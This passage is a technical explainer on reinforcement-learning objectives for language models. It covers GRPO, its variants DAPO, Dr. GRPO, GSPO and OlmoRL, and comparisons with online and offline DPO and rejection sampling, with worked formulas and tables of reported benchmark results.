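$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\right],\qquad \ell_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

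Here *i* numbers the answers and *t* the tokens within an answer, and

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

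The ratio *w* is a token's current probability divided by its probability under π<sub>old</sub>, the version of the policy that generated the answer. Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates with each batch, and the policy drifts away from π<sub>old</sub>. Clipping limits this drift. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the token still contributes in full, so that the update can correct it.

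The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO estimates token by token. If *u* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, then

$$D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, *u* is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19 before multiplication by β.

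In the original experiment, the DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question, set β to 0.04 and made one update per batch. The policy being updated was therefore still the one that had generated the answers, so every ratio equalled 1 and clipping had no effect. The DAPO team made 16 updates per batch, so its clipping settings mattered much more.

### What GRPO removes from PPO

GRPO takes the clipped ratio from PPO but calculates the advantage differently. PPO's value model predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the actual reward *R* minus the prediction *V* made just before that token:

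$$A_t=R-V(x,y_{<t})$$

An accurate value model can locate a mistake. Suppose it predicts 0.25 at the start of the cookie problem, 0.7 after the solution has correctly found that there are 96 cookies, and almost 0 after a wrong division. The final reward is 0, so the first token has an advantage of −0.25, the token with the mistake −0.7, and the tokens after it almost 0. With GRPO, all of these tokens have the same negative advantage, including those in the correct first step. (Most PPO implementations combine several predictions to reduce noise.)

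The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it must predict at every token while the reward normally arrives only at the end. GRPO avoids both problems but has to sample many answers to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but this requires a learned model that can judge steps, because a verifier that checks only the final answer can't score them.

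Tülu 3's RLVR stage used PPO, not GRPO. Lambert and colleagues got the best results when the value model started as a copy of a learned reward model, even though a program supplied the rewards. Adding the reward model's own scores to the verifier's rewards worsened the results.

### Eight answers to one prompt

The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers with rewards of 1 and 0, with and without division by the standard deviation.

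| Correct answers | Correct, divided | Wrong, divided | Correct, not divided | Wrong, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Even without division by the standard deviation, a rare correct answer has a larger advantage than a common one. In a group of eight answers, division multiplies every advantage by 3.0 if one answer is correct, by 2.3 if two are, and by 2.0 if four are. Relative to an evenly split group, division therefore raises the influence of a group with one correct or one wrong answer by about half. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy for the model.

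Very hard and very easy prompts have smaller advantages on average than evenly split ones. In a group of eight answers, the average size of the advantages is 0.66 when one answer is correct and 1.00 when four are. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, overstates the effect by describing very hard and very easy prompts as having larger advantages, which is true only of the one answer that differs from the rest. A developer may also want the extra weight on hard prompts, which is a bias only in the sense that training no longer maximises the average reward.

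For easy prompts, the extra weight makes verifier errors more harmful. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but the verifier rejects one because it ends in "∞" instead of "+∞". The rejected answer then has an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so the update teaches the model notation rather than mathematics. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.875 and +0.125. Verifier errors also tend to affect several answers to the same prompt. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, the prompt produces no update.

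When every answer in a group has the same reward, each advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of a small Llama model. The problem was to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 31 and a difference of 3. Every answer in the group was 17, which is correct, so the rewards had no effect on the probability of any of their tokens. If the objective includes a KL penalty, such a group can only pull the policy back towards the reference model.

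Uniform groups are common when problems are very easy or very hard for the model. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer, while a group of 64 has a 4% chance. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but they take more computing time and don't always produce better models. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on GSM8K with groups of 4 and 16. On a benchmark of altered GSM8K problems, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 40.3% after training with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, did slightly better with the larger groups (36.5% against 34.8%). There were only two runs per setting.

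Including very hard problems in training can lower a small model's accuracy. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on all five levels of MATH and another on levels 1 to 3 only. The model trained on levels 1 to 3 scored higher overall (38.4% against 36.6%) and even on level 5 (14.9% against 12.5%). For a model with 3 billion parameters, both training sets gave about 47%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that small models rarely write a correct answer to the hardest problems. This would explain why those problems didn't help, since a group of equally wrong answers produces no update, but not why they did harm. But the reward also included points for format, so wrong answers could still get different rewards, and the model may have learned from those differences.

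### Repairs for clipping, length and uniform groups

When the DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% by training the same base model with the reinforcement learning method from its R1 project. The DAPO team dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and then made five more changes one after another.

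| Training method | AIME 2024 | Fault that the change addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | Sound reasoning is penalised for running out of space |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% | Unlikely tokens can hardly become more likely |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | The model has no warning before the limit |
| + token-level loss | 42% | Tokens in long answers have too little weight |
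| + dynamic sampling | 50% | Uniform groups produce no update |

The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Likely tokens can therefore keep gaining probability, but unlikely ones that led to a correct answer gain very little. The DAPO team saw the policy's answers become nearly identical early in training, so it raised the upper limit to 1.28. It left the lower limit at 0.8 because a smaller value would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens almost to zero.

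The gradual length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the limit of 20,480. An answer halfway between these lengths loses 0.5 from its reward, which is otherwise 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full.

The table is weak evidence for the effect of each change. The team added the changes in a fixed order, so the gain from each may depend on those before it. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and although the team averaged 32 attempts at each, this doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The team also says dynamic sampling reaches the same performance in fewer steps, so part of its eight-point gain may come from faster learning rather than a higher final score.

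The token-level loss corrects a fault that Liu and colleagues analysed independently. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. In the group with two correct answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which works out at −0.0058 per token if the answer has 100 tokens but −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Short correct answers therefore get stronger encouragement per token than long ones. Long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, which can make wrong answers longer over time.

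Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. In their tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers kept getting longer under plain GRPO even after rewards had stopped rising quickly. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy was about the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may account for part of the growth in answer length, which many researchers had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reflect. They also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, so switching from GRPO to PPO wouldn't necessarily have avoided the problem.

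Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is almost the same as that of an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each answer with the average of the others. For the group with two correct answers, the older method gives +0.86 for each correct answer and −0.29 for each incorrect one. These are 8/7 of the values in the table.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO handle length slightly differently. DAPO divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group have equal weight before the advantage is applied. However, a token in a group of long answers still counts for less than one in a group of short answers. Dr. GRPO removes this difference too by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum length. DAPO also still divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, while Dr. GRPO does not.

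### When probability ratios become unreliable

Another repair deals with the ratio *w*. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO can make the training of very large models collapse, often irreversibly. The researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which have a mixture-of-experts design. In this design, each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated by the same answer. A token's probability can then jump for reasons that have little to do with the answer's quality.

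Their algorithm, GSPO, calculates one ratio for the whole answer, as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If one token in a 5,000-token answer becomes twice as likely and the others don't change, its own ratio is 2, but *s* is only 1.00014. GSPO clips whole answers at once, using narrow limits on this average (0.9997 and 1.0004 in the experiments). If every token in a good answer had become 0.05% more likely, GSPO would leave the entire answer out of the update. GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more from the same amount of computing. GRPO also needed an extra procedure that stored which experts the model used for each answer and reused them during training, while GSPO worked without it. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

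Zheng and colleagues attribute this success to a more appropriate ratio, but that explanation is less certain than the result. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a Qwen3 model of the same size with and without the ratio as a weight, clipping whole answers in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped. With limits as narrow as Zheng and colleagues used, most of the remaining weights are probably so close to 1 that removing them changes little. The benefit may therefore come from excluding whole answers that have drifted too far.

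Ratios can also be wrong because developers use two programs to run the same model. A fast one generates the answers and a slower one calculates the updates, and small numerical differences give the same token different probabilities. Truncated importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by a factor, which is the training program's probability for that token divided by the generation program's. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the factor is 1.2. Capping the factor prevents a few tokens with very large values from dominating the update.

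### How Olmo 3 combines the repairs

The Olmo 3 team built its own version of GRPO, OlmoRL, from several of these changes. If π<sub>gen</sub> is the probability from the generation program, ρ is the cap and *N* is the total number of tokens in the group, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}},\rho\right)\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

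with *A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*r*). The table compares it with the earlier versions.

| Algorithm | Divides by standard deviation | Averages the loss over | Clips | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Each answer, then the group | Tokens, equal limits | Yes |
| DAPO | Yes | All tokens in the group | Tokens, higher upper limit | No |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant length | Tokens, equal limits | No |
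| GSPO | Yes | Answers | Whole answers | Left out of the published formula |
| OlmoRL | No | All tokens | Tokens, higher upper limit | No |

OlmoRL also discards uniform groups and replaces them. DAPO's dynamic sampling generated answers to about three times as many prompts as each batch needed, whereas OlmoRL keeps generating new answers until it has enough useful ones. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, the team removed prompts that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts.

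The success of the final models doesn't show that every part is necessary. Reinforcement learning runs were too expensive for the team to test every combination. The team did try leaving out answers that reached the length limit, which had come with a six-point gain for DAPO, but found no consistent improvement. It also trained the original 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without truncated importance sampling. A later run with this correction and faster software performed about as well, although the faster software may have created more of the mismatches that the correction addresses.

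Dropping the KL penalty is the largest departure from the objective that DPO and the older reinforcement learning methods share. Liu and colleagues argue that a verifier removes the main reason for the penalty, because a rule-based program, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy's answers change. Without the penalty, developers also don't need to keep a reference model in memory. The Olmo 3 team reports that removing the penalty caused neither instability nor over-optimisation.

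Lambert and colleagues got a different result with Tülu 3. When they lowered the KL penalty in experiments on GSM8K, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. An accurate verifier protects only the ability it checks, so other abilities can still get worse. The Tülu 3 experiments went through about 7,500 maths problems roughly 13 times, whereas Olmo 3's data covered maths, code, constraints and chat. This broader data may have partly replaced the KL penalty in preserving the model's other abilities.

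Developers of large open models have continued to change the ratio and the clipping. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, another algorithm from the Qwen team, and links it to the Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text. Like GSPO, it is designed to prevent the instability that token ratios cause in mixture-of-experts models. GSPO remains in use, and *Glasseek* (October 2026) builds on it to train agents that search for information.

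## Does the gap come from the loss or from fresh answers?

GRPO usually gives higher maths scores than DPO, but most comparisons set online GRPO against offline DPO, so both the loss and the freshness of the answers differ. This is also true of Li's GSM8K test, in which a version of GRPO beat offline DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters. When researchers give DPO fresh answers as well, most or all of the gap usually disappears. The algebra helps explain this, since the two losses treat a pair of one right and one wrong answer almost the same way.

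### One pair under both losses

Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the cookie problem, one ending in 6 and the other in 3. The rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. With one update per batch, no KL penalty and no division by length, GRPO moves the model in the direction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)$$

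For the same pair, the DPO update differs from GRPO's only in the factor in front of the bracket. GRPO's factor is always 0.5. DPO's factor is β times the gradient weight, so with β = 0.1 it starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the right answer becomes more likely compared with the wrong one, relative to the reference model. Developers can offset the initial tenfold difference by adjusting the learning rate, so the main difference is that DPO's factor shrinks during training.

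The DPO and GRPO losses still match if both divide by answer length. In this respect, the original GRPO formula corresponds to Tülu 3's length-normalised DPO, and Dr. GRPO corresponds to plain DPO.

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to groups of any size. They call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, whatever the coefficients on the individual tokens. They prove that DPO and GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards both meet this definition. But the definition is so broad that two contrastive losses can train a model quite differently.

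Their proof also helps explain why subtracting one answer's gradient from another's helps. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt have much in common, so part of the random variation in their gradients cancels. If the gradients have correlation ρ, subtracting the best multiple of one from the other reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², or 36% when ρ is 0.6.

### Where the equivalence stops

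In a larger group, GRPO compares every right answer with every wrong one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the update for *m* right and *n* wrong answers in a group of *K*, again without clipping:

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right or wrong answers. With two right answers out of eight, the factor is 0.43, and the bracket is an average over 12 equally weighted pairs. DPO would give more weight to the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Each pair's gradient has the same direction under both losses, but the weighted sums can point in different directions, so the updates can differ despite the common structure shown by the theorem.

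GRPO also uses clipping, and DPO has no equivalent. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar comparison of right and wrong answers with the clipping left in. Wu and colleagues treat clipping as a minor addition, which some evidence supports. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, removed both the probability ratio and the clipping from GRPO, and the average scores of three small models on English maths benchmarks rose by between 0.1 and 1.0 points. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, removed only the clipping from a related method and kept the ratio, and accuracy fell below that of a version with neither. The two results are compatible because clipping protects against extreme ratios, so it has no purpose once the ratio is removed.

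Stale data breaks the equivalence in a more important way. When the policy generates both answers itself, the average two-answer GRPO update (without length division) equals the gradient of the policy's success rate. An update from stored pairs is not guaranteed to follow that gradient, as the harmful cases of likelihood displacement show. GRPO can also learn from older answers, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* concludes that developers then need to restrain the updates and shape the mix of training data.

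The two losses also use the reference model differently. In DPO it determines the weight of each pair, so training slows once the policy has separated the two answers. In GRPO it appears only in the KL penalty, which Wu and colleagues leave out and many developers have dropped. GRPO training slows because a successful policy rarely produces a mixed group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers. With two answers per group, 50% of groups are mixed when the policy solves a problem half the time, compared with 9.5% when it succeeds 95% of the time.

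### Two rollouts instead of sixteen

If GRPO works by contrasting right and wrong answers, groups of two answers should be enough to train a model. Wu and colleagues tested this on two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. Each run made ten passes over about 7,500 maths problems, so groups of two used 150,000 rollouts and groups of sixteen used 1.2 million. Training with groups of two took 21% as long as training with groups of sixteen and reached 98.1% of the average score.

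That percentage overstates how well the smaller groups did, because it includes what the models could do before training. The reasoning model scored 22.4% on AIME 2025 before training, 24.9% after training with groups of two, and 27.0% with groups of sixteen, so the smaller groups produced only a little over half of the larger groups' gain. The chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 42.8% to 46.8% with groups of two, and to 56.4% with groups of sixteen.

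Hard problems may explain part of this, because small groups more often miss a rare success. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that the model solves only on its tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues argue that eight groups of two find a right answer at least as often as one group of sixteen, provided that the model doesn't get worse in between. But in their runs, each problem got only 20 attempts over ten passes with groups of two, compared with 160 with groups of sixteen. If the success rate stays at 1%, the chance of at least one right answer is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160.

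Groups of two have one theoretical benefit. Every pair with one right and one wrong answer has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it no longer gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Averaged over many pairs, a right answer's advantage is 1 − *p* and a wrong answer's is −*p*, where *p* is the success rate. GRPO without the division gives the same values in large groups.

None of these runs used DPO. They show that GRPO can learn from pairs, but not how the two losses compare.

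### DPO with fresh answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared the losses directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 261,000 maths problems with known answers, filtered from the NuminaMath collection. One copy of the model generated answers and another was trained on them. They copied the trained model's weights to the generating model after every update in the online runs, after every 10 or 100 updates in the semi-online runs, and never in the offline run.

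A verifier marked each answer right or wrong. DPO trained on pairs made of a random right answer and a random wrong one. GRPO used all eight answers in each group, without dividing by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives accuracy on Math500 (500 problems from MATH), held-out NuminaMath problems and AMC23, a small set from an American school competition.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
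|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On Math500, online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, scores 5.0 points higher than offline DPO, and GRPO scores 0.6 points lower than online DPO. The stated errors on this benchmark are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the first difference is much clearer than the second. The errors come from sampling each trained model's answers 50 times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

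Refreshing the writer every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. Developers can therefore generate a large batch of answers in parallel while training continues, instead of pausing training for each batch.

The close match between online DPO and GRPO follows partly from how the maths experiment was set up. In the semi-online and online DPO runs, the team replaced the reference model with the current policy whenever it updated the model that generates the answers. If this happens before every update, the policy and the reference model are identical when the update begins, so every implicit reward is zero and DPO's factor stays at β/2. Online DPO then becomes almost the same update as GRPO on a pair, and the experiment hardly tests the shrinking weight that sets DPO apart. Offline DPO kept its original reference model, so the newer reference model, as well as the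 newer answers, may have contributed to the 5-point gain.

Refreshing the reference model also kept training stable. Without these refreshes, the answers in online DPO could keep getting shorter while accuracy on the validation problems fell. Short answers were more often right at the start of training, and this led the policy to shorten its answers too much.

### The same test on everyday requests

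The team's second experiment is cleaner in this respect because every DPO run kept a fixed reference model. It used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a learned reward model instead of a verifier. DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, while GRPO learned from the scores themselves. The team measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder requests, using GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4 as judges.

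| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 61.1 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 58.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 |

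(Two column headings in the paper's own table are apparently the wrong way round. The AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o stand under Arena-Hard there, but a later table in the same paper has them in the right place.)

Fresh answers again make a larger difference than the loss. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO is 23.4 points ahead of offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 12.2 points ahead on Arena-Hard. Online DPO also beats GRPO on AlpacaEval with either GPT-4o or GPT-4 as the judge. On Arena-Hard, GRPO is 3.9 points ahead of online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge and 5.1 points behind with GPT-4.

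The large gap reflects the number of distinct answers as well as how recent they were. Training ran for 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. Offline DPO reused the same pairs in every pass, while online DPO used new ones. The team chose the best checkpoint by its reward on other prompts, which limits the damage from repetition, but the online runs still had far more distinct answers. Quantity probably explains only part of such a gap, since new pairs from an updated model helped more than extra old pairs in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment.

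Further changes to the loss had little effect on maths. Lanchantin and colleagues tried DPO on every right–wrong pair in a group, and then added GRPO's loss to it, but neither change improved results substantially. Adding the SFT term that had helped Pang and colleagues didn't help either, and the team notes that the chosen answers' probabilities hadn't fallen much without it. Fresh answers may therefore prevent some of the likelihood displacement that the term is meant to correct. Larger groups helped GRPO up to a point. It scored 55.7% on Math500 with groups of 4, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12.

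The results show how much DPO gains from fresh answers, but not how much GRPO would lose without them, because the team didn't train GRPO on stored answers.

### Training on both kinds of reward

Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to train models on maths and everyday requests, one after the other or together. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

| Training data | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
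|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's Math500 score by 12.4 points, and chat training after maths erased the earlier gain. Mixing the two rewards in every batch preserved nearly all of the maths gain and slightly improved the chat scores. This is a good reason to mix them, or at least not to finish with chat alone.

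The highest chat scores came from training in sequence, but those models also had more training. The team suggests that maths training helps on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard because both contain some maths and coding requests. It ran this experiment only with online DPO, so it is unknown whether GRPO would give the same result.

### Learning only from right answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is an even simpler way to use a verifier. The developer samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Comparing this method with GRPO helps show whether the model needs to learn from its mistakes or only needs a supply of its own correct answers.

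In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran this comparison on arithmetic puzzles generated by a program. A puzzle might start with the whole numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them and ask for the sum, which is 210. Rejection sampling and GRPO both trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 100 puzzles with the same verifier, and each used 19,200 sampled answers. Rejection sampling drew all of its answers from the starting model, while GRPO drew 64 from the current policy at each of 300 steps.

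The starting model scored 67.3% on 300 new puzzles. Training on puzzles of mixed difficulty raised the score to 69.6% with rejection sampling and 78.8% with GRPO, a gap of 9.2 points. Training on easy puzzles gave 65.9% with rejection sampling and 74.3% with GRPO, a gap of 8.4 points. Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of settings for rejection sampling and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

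A further test used 73 puzzles that the starting model sometimes solved. GRPO led rejection sampling by 10.9 points. Running rejection sampling in three rounds, with new answers from the latest model each time, recovered 3.2 of those points. Chaudhry attributes about 30% of the gap to this change, but the figure is imprecise because re-testing a model on a different machine could shift its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 70% isn't purely the effect of learning from wrong answers, because GRPO also refreshed its answers a hundred times as often, used a higher learning rate and had more samples (19,200 against 14,016).

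The simpler method was also at a disadvantage because it kept every right answer, which let easy puzzles dominate its training data. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from hard puzzles, where GRPO made most of its gains. Capping the number of answers per puzzle might have narrowed the gap.

Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap when rejection sampling used fresh answers throughout. In each round of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000. The table shows average accuracy on Math500 and two harder benchmarks, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

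| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3% |
| Rejection sampling with ratio and clipping | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

With the ratio and clipping, rejection sampling came within 0.2 points of GRPO, even though it trained only on correct answers. The results were similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 27.6% with rejection sampling and 28.4% with GRPO. Rejection sampling learned faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

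The main evidence that DPO with fresh answers doesn't match GRPO is that iterative DPO trailed GRPO by 7.5 points, even though regularly refreshed answers should have helped it. But iterative DPO ran in a different codebase, so the loss wasn't the only difference. The gap also varied widely by benchmark: it was 14.3 points on Minerva Math, 5.3 on Math500 and 2.9 on OlympiadBench.

Carrino and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are essential, but their results clearly support this for only one of three models. They trained on 1,800 GSM8K problems and set all negative advantages to zero. With this change, the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.5% to 35.6%, whereas normal GRPO raised it to 50.9%. The change made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (70.6% against 71.0%), and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 1.7 points.

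Together, these studies suggest that fresh answers are the more consistent advantage. Learning from wrong answers seems to help some models but make little difference to others, and Chaudhry's result is compatible with either factor being important.

### Combining the two losses

Wang (2025), in *GIFT*, combines GRPO's groups with DPO's implicit reward. For each answer in a group, the method calculates the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. It then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, just as GRPO does with the verifier's rewards. The loss is the average squared difference between the two standardised values:

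$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GIFT}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(A_i-\hat A_i)^2\big]$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* comes from the verifier or reward model and *Â<sub>i</sub>* from the log-ratio. If two answers out of eight are right, training pushes the standardised log-ratio towards +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. DPO needs pairs to cancel the unknown term β log *Z*(*x*), but this method does it by subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes β from the formula.

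Wang proves that the loss is zero exactly when the policy has the form of the optimal policy π\* from the DPO derivation, for some β that may differ between prompts. The proof doesn't determine how far the policy will move from the reference model, since the optimal policy for any positive β has zero loss. The final policy must therefore depend on the training settings and the path training takes.

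GIFT scored 48.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval against GRPO's 35.3 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 61.4 against 53.1 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 4,291 in length against 2,203 for the smaller model. On Arena-Hard with a correction for style, GIFT scored 15.3 against 7.7 with the larger model, but 3.0 against 3.2 with the smaller one. Wang also reports that GIFT learned faster than GRPO, DAPO and GSPO on maths. The experiments didn't include online DPO, so they can't show whether the new loss works better than giving DPO fresh answers.

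### Longer reasoning remains untested

The direct evidence that online DPO matches GRPO comes from one starting model, with 8 billion parameters and answers of at most 2,048 tokens. Xiong and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, Chaudhry 4,352, and Carrino and colleagues only 512. Wu and colleagues allowed their reasoning model 8,192 tokens in training but 4,096 in testing, and they compared only group sizes. DAPO allowed up to 20,480 tokens, but none of these studies compares online DPO with GRPO on reasoning traces that long.

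The result could be different for long answers because DPO's margin adds up changes over all tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in a right answer by 0.001 nats, on average, and lowered that of each token in a wrong answer by the same amount. With β = 0.1 and answers of 500 tokens, the margin is 0.1 and the gradient weight is still 0.48. With 20,000 tokens, the margin is 4 and the weight is only 0.02, so DPO would almost stop learning from such pairs after a tiny change per token. GRPO's advantages don't shrink as these changes add up. Developers could avoid the problem by dividing the margin by answer length or by refreshing the reference model often. Lanchantin and colleagues did the latter for maths, but only with short answers.

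## How do open recipes combine the stages?

Almost every open recipe begins with SFT. Some developers then use DPO alone, some use reinforcement learning alone, and some use both. In 2026, several added a stage that merges specialist models into one.

"Open" can describe two kinds of model. Developers of open-weight models, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, publish the finished model but not its training data. Developers of fully open models, such as Olmo 3, also publish the data, the code and a checkpoint from each stage, so outsiders can rerun the training. The table lists the main stages, mostly as Lambert and Timbers outline them.

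| Model | Released | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
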